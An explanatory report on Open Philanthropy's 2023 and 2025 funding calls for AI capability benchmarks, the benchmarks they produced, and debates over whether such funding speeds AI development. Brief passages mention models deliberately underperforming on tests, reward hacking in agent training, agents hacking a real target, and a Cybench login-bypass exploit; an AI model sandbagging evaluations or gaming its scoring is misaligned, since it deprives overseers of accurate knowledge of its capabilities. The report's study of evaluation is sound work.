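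The list drew on priorities set out by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. It had no separate entry for biological weapons. The funder expected AI systems to become good at AI research before other sciences, so it treated that skill as an early warning of ability in biology, chemistry and weapons development. Applicants could propose other capabilities if they showed how each was necessary for a particular catastrophe.

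Open Philanthropy's 2025 call was considerably narrower than its 2023 call. In 2023, one of its main questions was whether agents could replace people in professions that employ much of the workforce, so a realistic test of how well agents do accounting or customer service would have suited the call well. In 2025, applicants proposing the same test would have had to explain how it was connected to a catastrophe.

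The tasks also had to be harder. In its 2023 call, Open Philanthropy had asked for some tasks that take a typical expert a few hours. In 2025 it thought applicants would probably need tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or longer, because models were quickly reaching the top of existing tests. Models scored below 2 percent on FrontierMath when Epoch AI released it, and OpenAI later reported a score of 25 percent for its o3 model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o3 scored 87.7 percent, compared with 69.7 percent for experts with PhDs. The funder wanted benchmarks that would take longer to saturate, which happens when leading systems all score too high for the results to distinguish between them.

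Open Philanthropy also wanted the tests to be difficult so that they could "rule in" a risk, meaning that a high score would be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Many existing tests could only rule risks out. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about hacking is unlikely to break into a power station, but a model that can answer them may still be unable to do it.

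It is hard for a single test to both rule out a dangerous capability and confirm one. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10 percent chance that a model could carry out a serious cyberattack. Every dangerous model would pass an easy test, but so would 60 percent of the others. Failing this test rules out the danger, but passing it raises the chance only to about 16 percent. Half of dangerous models would pass a much harder test, as would 1 percent of the others. Passing that test raises the chance to about 85 percent, but failing it lowers the chance only to about 5 percent.

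Harder tests therefore complement easier ones but are a poor replacement for them. Even a very hard benchmark might not be enough to show that a model poses a risk. Open Philanthropy thought evaluators would probably also need to try hard to get the best performance out of a model, test it after release, and work closely with experts on each threat.

Open Philanthropy also became stricter about scientific method. In 2023 it gave less explicit attention to contamination, which happens when test problems end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. In 2025 it expected applicants to guard against this, for example by keeping some problems private and comparing scores on the private and public ones. Applicants also had to document the model, its surrounding software and the prompts.

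### Evaluation methods and access for outsiders

The other two parts of the 2025 call didn't require a new benchmark. One was for the science of evaluation. Evaluators could measure what a model did at the time but had trouble predicting what the next one would do, or what the same model would do with better tools and instructions. The text that Coefficient Giving still publishes lists dozens of open questions, such as whether cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones and whether evaluators can detect a model that has been altered to do badly on a particular test. It also suggests planning for bounties for outsiders who beat the scores that companies report, since a higher score would show that a company had underestimated its model.

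This part allowed some methods that the 2023 benchmark call had excluded. Applicants could propose randomised trials of how much a model helps novices, or studies of how tricking a model into answering affects its performance. The purpose was still to measure capabilities. Tests of fairness or of how reliably a model refuses harmful requests still had no obvious place in the call.

The remaining part dealt with access for third-party evaluators. Coefficient Giving considered independent checks necessary because companies have an incentive to play down the risks of their own models, but it thought companies were likely to restrict access further as they tightened their security. Applicants could study the minimum information evaluators need, the legal protection they should have, or how to test models that a company uses only internally.

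Applicants could also work on technical ways to check a model without seeing inside it. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, so a company might prove that a score came from a particular model while keeping the model secret. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer where the evaluator's test could be run on the company's model without either side seeing the other's material. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that using such methods on the largest models would require significant breakthroughs.

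A week before the deadline of 1 April 2025, Open Philanthropy had received many strong proposals for benchmarks related to catastrophic risks, but the other two areas still had obvious gaps. Researchers already knew how to build benchmarks, and the 2023 call had given them practice, but few had worked on secure access.

### What the 2025 call funded, and what came next

The amount funded through the 2025 call is unclear. Open Philanthropy gave a total in the closing notices for both 2023 calls, but in its notice of 14 April 2025 it only referred late applicants to its AI governance call. It recommended $615,000 over two years to the University of Illinois for research on zero-knowledge proofs in third-party evaluations. The subject closely matches the access part of the 2025 call, but the grant may not have come through it.

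The range of $200,000 to $5 million doesn't help much either, because it applies to each grant and the number of grants is unknown. Open Philanthropy opened a separate call for technical safety researchers at about the same time, with a deadline of 15 April.

Evaluators could also apply through Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which listed model evaluations among the eligible subjects, along with law, international agreements and several others. First grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. The call closed on 25 January 2026, and the funder said it would probably open more governance calls but hadn't decided when.

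Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have opened another call specifically for evaluation by October 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* on using AI for forecasting closed in February 2026, shortly before the organisation announced that it was winding down its forecasting fund. Another call, on engineered biological threats, had a May deadline. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertised a Coefficient Giving call worth $10 million to $30 million on AI and health, with particular attention to poorer countries. Coefficient Giving's open programme for training and events names model evaluation as a relevant field, but Coefficient Giving says the programme is not mainly for direct work in such fields.

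Coefficient Giving has continued to pay for evaluation without a new call, as its large renewal for Epoch AI shows. When it closed the governance call, it said it was moving more staff time towards finding and filling important gaps itself. In March 2026, its chief executive likewise promised more "proactive and ambitious grantmaking". This may suit urgent work, since staff can approach a capable organisation without waiting for it to apply. It also makes the funder's influence harder to study. The 2023 and 2025 calls stated publicly what the funder wanted and would refuse, but staff who approach an organisation directly don't have to publish this.

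## What did the grants produce, and who used it?

Open Philanthropy made at least 21 grants, mostly to universities, through its 2023 call for benchmarks. The grants supported at least four public benchmarks: LAB-Bench, which tests biology research skills; Cybench, which tests hacking; TheAgentCompany, which tests office work; and *ML Research Benchmark* (2024), which tests AI research. The table lists the grants by size and includes an output only if its creators thank Open Philanthropy for funding and its subject matches the grant's.

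| Recipient | Amount | What the grant was for | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | $2,946,250 | Biology research | LAB-Bench |
| Stanford University (Percy Liang) | $2,937,000 | Hacking | Cybench |
| New York University | $2,077,350 | Cyber operations | – |
| University of Maryland | $1,721,079 | Cybersecurity | – |
| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | Evaluating, replicating and conducting research | – |
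| Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | Speeding up AI research | Possibly *ML Research Benchmark* |
| Princeton University (Karthik Narasimhan) | $1,045,620 | Software engineering | – |
| Stanford University (Tatsunori Hashimoto) | $880,000 | Coming up with research ideas | – |
| Princeton University (Arvind Narayanan) | $863,143 | AI research and development | – |
| University of Illinois Foundation (Daniel Kang) | $800,000 | Hacking | – |
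| Boston University | $756,396 | Academic machine learning research | – |
| UC Berkeley | $739,866 | Software engineering | – |
| University of Oxford | $622,167 | Replicating computational science papers | – |
| FutureSearch | $606,600 | Forecasting geopolitical events | – |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $547,452 | Web-based office work | TheAgentCompany |
| Metaculus | $532,400 | Forecasting tournaments between AI and people | – |
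| Cambridge in America | $517,693 | Data science | – |
| Straumli | $400,000 | Hacking | – |
| Matthew Kenney | $397,350 | Speeding up AI research | Possibly *ML Research Benchmark* |
| Daniel Kang (second grant) | $265,000 | Hacking | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute | $100,000 | Forecasting | – |

These grants add up to $21.5 million. Open Philanthropy put the total at $25 million when it closed the call, so a few are probably missing from the table. The amounts come from the grant pages of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, except for Hashimoto's $880,000, which is from the funder's text as quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*.

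A dash in the last column doesn't mean that a grant failed. Open Philanthropy published what each grant was for but not what came of it. For example, it announced that the Center for Open Science would spend two years building a systematic benchmark of scientific research, but to find out how that went, readers have to look for a paper or ask the Center. Some work may never become public, since Coefficient Giving says that evaluators have used some tasks from the call privately.

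After supporting Daniel Kang's hacking benchmarks in January 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended another $265,000 in April 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks*. Staff were presumably satisfied with the first grant, since they recommended more money.

### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy wanted early warning of agents that could replace people in common professions, cause large-scale destruction, or greatly speed up research and development. About 43 percent of the money in the table went to tests of research skills in biology, AI and other sciences, 38 percent to tests of hacking, 13 percent to tests of software engineering, data science and office work, and 6 percent to tests of forecasting. Tests of hacking and AI research together received more than half of the money, well before the 2025 call named them as priorities.

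Only the Carnegie Mellon grant clearly covered ordinary office jobs. Open Philanthropy described the grant's subject as the web-based work of software engineers, managers and accountants. The grant made up less than 3 percent of the money, so the call produced little evidence about most professions in which agents might replace people.

### Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 Capture the Flag challenges from four security competitions held between 2022 and 2024, all with professional-level tasks. The competitions set these challenges for human teams. Each challenge hides a secret string, called the flag, in a vulnerable system or file, and a team proves it has solved the challenge by submitting the flag.

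In one challenge, the agent has to get past a website's login page, which asks for a username, a password and several one-time codes. The agent receives the site's source code. One file contains the username and password, which are both "admin". Another checks the codes with a loose comparison that treats the value "true" as equal to any ordinary text. An agent that notices both mistakes can log in by sending "true" in place of the codes, and the site then returns the flag.

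The agent scores one point for finding the flag and none otherwise. Many challenges were too hard for the models of 2024, so Zhang and colleagues also split each challenge into smaller questions, such as which file contains the login details, and gave partial credit for correct answers. They measured each challenge's difficulty by the fastest human team's time in the competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

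Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the eight models tested, solving 7 of the 40 challenges (17.5 percent) without help, and GPT-4o came second with 5. Each model had only one attempt at each challenge, so a gap of two could easily be chance. Without help, no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. OpenAI's o1-preview solved only 4 challenges but answered the largest share of the smaller questions, 46.8 percent, so partial credit measured progress that the main score missed.

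These scores probably understate what the models could do. In the main test, each agent could take at most 15 actions per challenge and see only its last three steps, while the human teams had hours. The software around the model also mattered. In another test with three attempts per challenge, a more flexible terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5 to 20 percent but cut GPT-4o's from 17.5 to 10 percent. An evaluator who used the same setup for every model would therefore have underestimated at least one of them.

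Cybench met two of the call's criteria well, since its hardest tasks take many hours and its difficulty rises gradually. Its construct validity is weaker, because a competition challenge has a known solution and usually tests one skill, while a real attacker doesn't know whether a weakness exists and may have to combine several skills. Coefficient Giving calls the skills in Cybench a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability, and notes that the benchmark doesn't directly test whether a model can find flaws unknown to the software's maker, which are the most valuable kind.

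Later scores are also harder to interpret. Models trained since 2024 may have seen the solutions, so a high score could partly reflect memory. The competitions had published their challenges with detailed explanations, and Zhang and colleagues released their own code and data. This had little effect on the 2024 scores, because nearly half of the challenges were newer than the training data of every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

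Zhang and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for funding, and one of them, Percy Liang, leads the work under the Stanford grant. However, Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* dates the award to July 2024, and the paper first appeared in August. The project must have been well under way by July, either because the researchers had started without the money or because they knew it was coming. The grant may therefore have made less difference than the acknowledgement suggests. Much of the money may have gone to later work, since it would come to about $73,000 for each of the paper's 40 challenges.

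### LAB-Bench

FutureHouse, a nonprofit that aims to automate scientific research, released LAB-Bench in July 2024. In *LAB-Bench*, Rodriques (2024) says Open Philanthropy's support made the work possible and also thanks Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The timing resembles Cybench's, with only four months between the release and the award date in Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*.

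The benchmark has 2,457 multiple-choice questions about the everyday work of biologists, such as finding a result in the literature, reading a figure or looking up a gene in a database. For one set, the designers introduced errors into laboratory procedures, and the model had to work out how to fix them. The hardest set contains 41 "cloning scenarios", in which the model must work through a multi-step plan for cutting and joining DNA. Rodriques expected each scenario to take a trained molecular biologist at least 10 minutes.

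Models could decline to answer, so the results include precision, the share of attempted questions that a model got right. A model that attempted 10 of the 41 cloning scenarios and got 6 right would have a precision of 60 percent, despite solving only 15 percent of the set. Some models did better than chance on precision by skipping hard questions and guessing on easier ones.

At first, every model did much worse than people in every category, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly beat them on precision when reading tables. People could use search engines and specialist software, while the models had no tools, which put the models at a disadvantage in about half of the categories. But on the cloning scenarios, the human score may be far below what a motivated expert would achieve, because many of the human participants didn't think these questions were worth their time.

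By February 2025, Coefficient Giving was citing LAB-Bench as a benchmark at or near saturation, because a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten people in two of five categories. That was a little early, since a model can match people and still have plenty of room to improve. But scores kept rising, and *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems have come close to the maximum or done better than people in several categories, including the cloning scenarios. The database questions remain difficult.

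Rodriques had argued that high accuracy on the cloning scenarios would probably show that an AI system was useful to molecular biologists. Models have now passed the human score, but Laurent and colleagues repeat the warning that it may be too low. They have replaced the scenarios with a harder test, in which a model has to design the complete procedure, including the DNA and enzymes, and a program simulates the experiment to see whether it would work. This is much closer to a biologist's job, and the answers are almost impossible to guess. However, the test has only 14 tasks, so each one changes the score by about 7 percentage points.

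The rest of LABBench2 makes similar changes. Models have to write their own answers and often have to find the right paper before they can read the figure in it. Their accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the corresponding parts of LAB-Bench. Some of that drop comes from harder questions, but it also suggests the original format made models look better at real research than they were.

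### Office work and AI research

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software company with its own websites and data. An AI agent can use a project board, a code repository, a chat service and shared files, and can talk to simulated colleagues, whose replies come from language models. For example, it might have to ask a colleague for a missing figure before it can finish a report. Xu, Song and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for a grant without saying which one, but the paper's subject closely matches that of Carnegie Mellon's grant.

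Simulated colleagues are a practical substitute for real people in tests like Open Philanthropy's example of an agent that hires a cook. They cost little, are always available and let researchers repeat the test many times. They also make the test less realistic, because a language model playing a busy manager may reply faster and more clearly than a real manager would.

Each task has several checkpoints, so an agent gets partial credit for unfinished work. The best agent completed 30 percent of the tasks on its own. Xu and colleagues concluded that agents could do a good portion of the simpler tasks but not the long, difficult ones. Other researchers have since built on the benchmark. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) used it as the basis for a test of agents with many more tools, partly because the original was closer to real applications than the alternatives.

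The funding of *ML Research Benchmark* is less clear. The paper thanks Open Philanthropy in its acknowledgements, and its subject fits both the grant to Matthew Kenney and the one to the Algorithmic Research Group. Good Ventures describes the Algorithmic Research Group grant as following support from September 2023, two months before the call for proposals opened, so the funder was already interested in tests of AI research by then. The paper also thanks Ajeya Cotra, who ran the call, for feedback. Feedback from a funder's staff can improve a project, but it also lets the funder shape the work after awarding the money.

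### How governments and companies used the benchmarks

According to Coefficient Giving, the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and its American counterpart used both Cybench and LAB-Bench to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. Coefficient Giving has an interest in showing that its grants were useful, but it cites the institutes' published reports. If its account is right, both benchmarks were in use within about seven months of publication, which is fast for academic research.

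One reason may be that anyone could run them. The British institute and OpenAI already tested models on hacking competitions, but Zhang and colleagues point out that they hadn't published those tests, so nobody else could repeat them. The existing public collections used challenges for school and university students. Without Cybench, the institutes would still have been able to measure hacking, but outsiders would have found it harder to check or compare the results. Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench* provides a version of the biology benchmark for the British institute's free testing software, so a researcher can run it on a new model with a single command.

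AI companies used LAB-Bench too. Laurent and colleagues cite results from Anthropic among their evidence that models had reached or passed human scores. OpenAI evidently found the questions about laboratory procedures useful enough to fix their main weakness, since Laurent and colleagues say it rewrote them so that models had to answer in their own words.

The effects of these tests are harder to identify. Low scores gave companies no reason to delay a release. As scores rose, they showed that models were getting better at skills that dangerous work might require, but a model that reads scientific figures as well as a biologist can't necessarily help someone make a weapon. A company or government would need further tests before acting on such a result. The benchmarks were better suited to tracking progress between models and showing evaluators when to look more closely.

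### Did the results bring experts closer together?

Open Philanthropy hoped that high scores would make sceptics take the risks more seriously and that low scores would reassure worried experts for the time being. Asking the same experts for their forecasts before and after they saw the results would test this directly. Neither a benchmark's existence nor its popularity shows whether experts changed their views, since sceptics and worried experts can run the same test and disagree about what it means.

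Cybench's first results were a poor guide to what later models could do. Without help, no model solved a task that had taken the best human team more than 11 minutes, but this only showed what those models could do with that software and 15 actions. The results should have reassured the worried experts, though not for long, because OpenAI's agents have since hacked Hugging Face, a real target rather than an exercise.

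LAB-Bench tested the other half of the plan, since its scores rose high enough to be used as evidence against sceptics. But a sceptic could reasonably reply that models can guess on multiple-choice questions, that the human scores were doubtful, and that answering questions about research isn't the same as doing it. The benchmark's creators made much the same points. Rodriques had also said from the start that matching people across the benchmark was necessary but not sufficient for a useful AI collaborator.

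A middling score is even easier to interpret in opposite ways. An enthusiast could say the 30 percent on TheAgentCompany showed that agents were already doing nearly a third of the tasks in a simulated workplace, while a sceptic could reply that the other 70 percent included the difficult work that companies pay experienced staff to do.

Open Philanthropy had sought conditional forecasts in its much smaller companion call. These could have helped here, because experts who make them commit in advance to what a score would mean. If the aim was agreement, an extra million may have been better spent on that call.

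The benchmarks were more useful as early warnings. In July 2024, models scored below human level on almost all of LAB-Bench. By early 2025 they matched people in two of its five categories, and they later reached near saturation in several. Anyone following the scores could see the change coming, even if they disagreed about its importance.

The warning period was short compared with the length of the grants, though. FutureHouse's two-year grant began in March 2024, and Laurent (2026) announced LAB-Bench's successor on 5 February 2026, about a month before the grant was due to end. Several other grants in the table also covered two years. Researchers who spent the full two years building a test would have released it when models were two years more advanced than those available when they designed it. FutureHouse avoided this by publishing LAB-Bench after four months, which gave evaluators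 more than a year of use before it needed replacing.

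## Does paying for benchmarks speed up AI development?

Paying for benchmarks probably speeds up AI development a little, though nobody has measured by how much. In September 2023, before Open Philanthropy opened that year's calls, Ajeya Cotra wrote in an email to experts that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer, but thought the benefits would outweigh the harm.

### How a benchmark could speed things up

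A company whose agent is bad at office work has to find out which changes make it better. With a good test, its researchers can try ten versions, keep the one that scores highest and start again, instead of relying on impressions. Managers can also use a public benchmark to see how far they are behind a rival, which gives them a reason to put more people on the problem.

Benchmark scores can also attract investors. If an agent does well on realistic accounting tasks, a commercial product may be close, and the resulting investment pays for more staff and computing power. Open Philanthropy made such investment more likely by preferring tasks from common, well-paid jobs.

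The grant can also pay directly for better agents. A benchmark's designers have to run an agent on it, and a poorly built agent would make the model look weaker than it is, so they have a legitimate reason to build a good one. Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy told applicants in the webinar for the 2023 calls that he expected some work on agents, but that most of the effort should go into measurement.

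People who worry about catastrophic risk think faster progress leaves less time for safety research and for governments to respond. If they are right, a funder who pays to measure a danger could also make it arrive sooner.

### The case for measuring anyway

The first argument for funding benchmarks is that Open Philanthropy considered accurate tests necessary for if-then commitments and similar safeguards to work. A developer that underestimates its model's capabilities may also protect it too weakly against theft.

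Paul Christiano made a fuller case for sharing information about AI capabilities in 2023, when he ran the Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of the team that became METR. He argued that people who build language models already have a good sense of what they can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else, and those most eager to push the technology forward learn the least. In what he called a wild guess, he put the benefits of sharing this information at five to ten times the harm from speeding up AI development. He had also encouraged the team to do this work, so he wasn't a neutral judge of it.

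Christiano thought the acceleration did little harm, partly because a later slowdown would offset some of it. If companies neglect agents today, easy improvements accumulate, and a later surge of investment can make them quickly. Making those improvements now leaves fewer for later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later on, and that a day was worth about twice as much once AI had become powerful, because researchers could study dangerous systems directly and governments would be paying attention. On those numbers, the gain and the loss cancel out. But he considered any later slowdown from zero to 0.9 days plausible, and if it is only a tenth of a day, a later day has to be worth ten times as much as one now to offset the loss.

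One of Christiano's supporting arguments now looks weaker. He considered agents a relatively safe form of AI because they work in steps that people can follow, and he thought they might become as useful as people before "reward hacking", in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring, became serious. A critic replied that companies would instead train agents by trial and error in complicated environments, and companies have since done a lot of this. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for Epoch AI, and reward hacking was among the interviewees' main concerns. That makes faster progress on agents look less safe than Christiano hoped, but it doesn't affect his point that outsiders need to know what agents can do.

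### Cotra's survey

Cotra worried about the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects them all. The action goes ahead even if only the most optimistic of them thinks it is a good idea, so she wanted to check that she wasn't about to impose her own mistake on everyone else.

For example, if ten funders are each considering a harmful project, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If they vote first and go ahead only with at least six in favour, the chance falls below 1 percent. Cotra's survey was a rough version of such a vote.

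She sent it to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Thirty replied. The main question was whether running the call would be good or bad overall.

| Overall view | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Leaned positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaned negative | 1 |
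| Negative | 0 |

Their first reactions were more mixed. Sixteen instinctively liked the idea, 11 felt torn or found it complicated, and three gave other answers. Twenty-five of the 30 rated the independence of their own thinking 4 or 5 out of 5.

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, a majority (25 of 47) would still have been in favour.

Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, had no idea whether the call would do good. He thought evaluations might create false confidence by missing the real problems. Even accurate ones might not help, since he saw no workable plan for responding once a dangerous capability appeared. These concerns would apply even if benchmarks didn't speed up AI at all. He preferred to work on hard limits for current methods right away.

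Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, leaned positive but felt torn. His answer depended on how much research on advanced agents the call would fund. He said that spending $5 million to train leading models on a wide range of games seemed bad, but that training runs costing less than about $1 million were probably good on balance. The final call allowed grants of up to $3 million, but for benchmarks rather than large training runs, so it was mostly consistent with his distinction.

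The survey is good evidence that Cotra's view wasn't unusual among her peers, but weaker evidence that it was right. She chose the respondents herself. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people close to MIRI, and invited suggestions for groups she had missed, but all the respondents worked on existential risk. People in that community probably worry about acceleration more than most, so their approval is stronger evidence on this question. But it is little evidence of what labour economists, for example, would have thought of paying for tests of how well AI can replace office workers.

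The respondents' errors may not have been independent either. Cotra gave her own conclusion in the invitation and linked to her one-page summary of the arguments. People who read the same summary and talk to the same colleagues can easily make the same mistake, in which case 30 answers are weaker evidence than 30 independent ones would be.

Some respondents also had reasons to stay on good terms with the funder. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI and Buck Shlegeris leads Redwood Research, both of which have since received substantial support from the funder. Another respondent, Christiano, is married to Cotra. An anonymous survey run by somebody else would have been more convincing, though none of this shows that anyone answered insincerely.

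The main question also excluded opportunity cost, meaning what else Cotra could do with her time and money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave the most positive answer available, thought there was about a 50 percent chance that she had something better to do. Jonathan Uesato, equally positive, was even more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities, because he saw them as more focused on safety and less directly tied to general progress. Open Philanthropy moved toward such tests with its 2025 call.

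### The complaint about two grants

In 2024 a critic on an online forum pointed out that at least two of the benchmark grants went to professors who were also developing agents. Karthik Narasimhan, who led the software engineering project at Princeton, described his goal as building intelligent agents that learn from experience and existing human knowledge. Graham Neubig, who led the office-work project at Carnegie Mellon, had co-founded All Hands AI, the company behind an open-source software agent then called OpenDevin.

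One commenter replied that a funder can reasonably pay for the useful part of someone's work even if it dislikes the rest. The danger is that the money also subsidises the rest. Benchmarks limit this danger because it is unusually easy to check whether the researcher delivered one. He thought a benchmark could give developers a target, but would probably replace a similar one, and was more likely to add something new by informing the public. He was still mildly sceptical of the grants because he expected many such projects to be underwhelming.

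Another reply was that the grants could draw academics into AI safety. On that view, spending about $1.5 million on the two projects would be poor value if it led to one more person working on safety a year later, and excellent value if it led to ten.

The critic was right about the overlap, but the overlap doesn't show that the grants paid for work on agents beyond what the tests needed. People who build agents know where agents fail, which helps them write good tests, but they also learn from those tests before anyone else does. To find out whether a grant improved OpenDevin, an outsider would need to know how the team divided its time and whether the company's agent changed because of what the team learned from the benchmark. Open Philanthropy's short grant descriptions don't include this information.

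### From test to training material

Critics have also accused Open Philanthropy of paying for targets for AI companies to aim at, by supporting Epoch AI, the maker of FrontierMath. They argue that if researchers build a test of something people still do better than AI, companies will work to raise their scores on it. Epoch AI accepts that many of its projects may advance the technology, and gives the mathematics benchmark it built with OpenAI as an example. It says it is neutral on whether AI progress is good and chooses projects to improve public understanding.

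There is little evidence that developers have tried to raise scores on the funded benchmarks in particular. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran LAB-Bench, the biology benchmark, but a company can use a test to check its progress without training its models for it. The rise in scores doesn't show whether they did, because models were improving at many things at once.

There is better evidence that tests like these make useful training material. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful strategies more likely. This requires a task, an environment to work in and a grader, which are also the main parts of a benchmark for agents. *RL Environments at Scale* (Brown, 2025) presents a single reusable environment as a way to connect evaluation, synthetic data generation and training.

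Training and testing call for similar task designs. If every attempt at a task succeeds or every attempt fails, a model learns nothing from it under common training methods, which compare better attempts with worse ones. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted models to succeed at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, and one wanted a smooth range of difficulty. Open Philanthropy asked for realistic tasks at many levels of difficulty, which are also good for training.

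Companies now buy this material in bulk. An employee of one supplier told Barber and Denain that demand for training environments was perhaps 10 to 20 times that for benchmarks. Typical prices were $200 to $2,000 a task, and a convincing copy of a complex product such as Slack could cost around $300,000. Palazzolo reported in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet, which sells copies of popular apps for training, had reached a valuation of $750 million.

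At those prices, the funded benchmarks would add little to what companies can buy. Cybench's 40 challenges would cost $8,000 to $80,000 at typical rates, or $800,000 at the rare top price of $20,000 each. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year, 40 times the total of Open Philanthropy's 2023 benchmark call. Even that is small compared with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

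Price is an imperfect guide to influence. The market was much less developed when the first grants went out, and suppliers can learn from a well-designed public test how to make thousands more like it. Prime Intellect, which offers bounties for training environments, has included some based on prominent benchmarks. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that people who create benchmarks others use were probably the best suited to building environments. If so, a grant could speed up AI more by training people who can build environments than by producing a public test.

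### The Mechanize dispute

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, launched Mechanize with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had also worked at Epoch. They wanted to automate the whole economy. SiliconANGLE (2026) described Mechanize's products as simulated workplaces, benchmarks and grading systems that can test and train AI agents.

The launch drew fierce criticism. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) quoted Holly Elmore, head of the campaign group PauseAI US, calling Besiroglu a traitor. Habryka, who had leaned positive in Cotra's survey, now said the launch came close to confirming that Epoch's research had fed directly into work on the most advanced AI, according to Liberal.gr's *Διάσημος ερευνητής λανσάρει αμφιλεγόμενη startup για να αντικαταστήσει τους εργαζόμενους με AI*.

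The critics made two accusations. One was that the founders had taken money meant for AI safety and used the results to speed up AI. Barnett denied this. He said the company had separate funding and no plans to make meaningful use of benchmarks, data or tools from his earlier work, and that as far as he knew, no grant that had supported him required him to slow AI down. One critic thought the word "meaningful" could still allow a lot of use, but nobody in the exchange produced evidence that Mechanize had taken anything from Epoch.

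The other accusation concerned trust. An AI forecasting group benefits from employing people who disagree about AI's risks, because staff who were all convinced of the danger would be poorly placed to notice their own errors. But if the less worried employees leave to build AI with the skills and reputation they gained there, funders may stop supporting mixed groups. Some commenters thought this obliged employees not to make that move too soon. Others replied that Epoch had never promised to be a safety organisation, that its founders were openly sceptical about AI risk, and that people have a right to change jobs.

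Open Philanthropy kept funding Epoch after the departures. It had given Epoch about $13.2 million by the end of 2024. It gave another $8.5 million in the month Mechanize launched, and has given about $26 million since then under its new name.

Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026) reported that Mechanize had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, and that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of its staff and license its technology. In September 2026, Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) cited a Business Insider report that Google had completed the hiring deal to improve its coding AI. Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August.

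This is the clearest known route from Open Philanthropy's evaluation funding to AI development. The grants helped pay for Epoch, where the founders studied what AI can't yet do, and Google, one of the largest developers, later wanted their skills enough to discuss paying $1.5 billion. It is harder to say how much of this the grants caused. Without Epoch, the founders might have gone to an AI company years earlier, and Google could have bought training environments from other suppliers. Still, Google would have had little reason to discuss paying that much if those suppliers had been good substitutes.

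### How to tell what a grant caused

A grant speeds up AI only if a capability arrives sooner than it would have without the grant. If a grant pays for a spreadsheet benchmark that comes out in January and agents master it by December, the grant may have saved developers six months of trial and error. It may also have saved them no time, because they already had an equally good private test.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing proposals that Open Philanthropy narrowly accepted with ones it narrowly rejected. If AI agents later improved faster at the skills covered by the accepted proposals, the benchmarks might be the reason. Researchers would have to measure that improvement on separate, private tests, because a company can raise its score on a public benchmark by training on very similar tasks without making its agents much more useful. The comparison would still be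 rough because there are only a couple of dozen grants, and several cover the same skills. Progress in one skill also spreads to others, which would hide part of any effect.

Company records would be more informative because they could show which benchmarks guided training decisions, whether staff turned public tasks into training environments, and what the company would otherwise have bought. Investors' records could show whether a deal depended on a benchmark result. Companies rarely publish such records, and a funder that pays for a benchmark can't force them to.

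If the researchers behind Cybench would have finished it without Open Philanthropy's grant, the funder deserves less credit for the warning as well as less blame for any acceleration. But the two effects can differ in size. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build their own tests and weak reasons to share them. If a company would have built a similar test privately, a public benchmark speeds it up only slightly but gives everyone else information they would not have had.

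## Has funding changed which safety questions are studied?

Funding has probably changed which safety questions researchers study, though by less than the grant figures suggest. In 2024, most of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants went to evaluation, largely because of its 2023 call for benchmarks. It is harder to show that the money drew researchers away from other questions, because interest in testing was also growing for other reasons.

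### A count of Open Philanthropy's grants

In October 2024 Tom Barnes spent a few hours reviewing Open Philanthropy's public grant database. He counted $28 million for technical AI safety that year, excluding policy work. About $19 million of that, or 68 percent, went to evaluation and benchmarking. Much smaller sums went to interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), robustness (how well a model withstands attacks and unfamiliar situations), forecasting, fieldbuilding and a few other areas. Excluding evaluation and benchmarking, Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants had fallen by about 80 percent since 2022, which implies a drop from roughly $45 million to $9 million.

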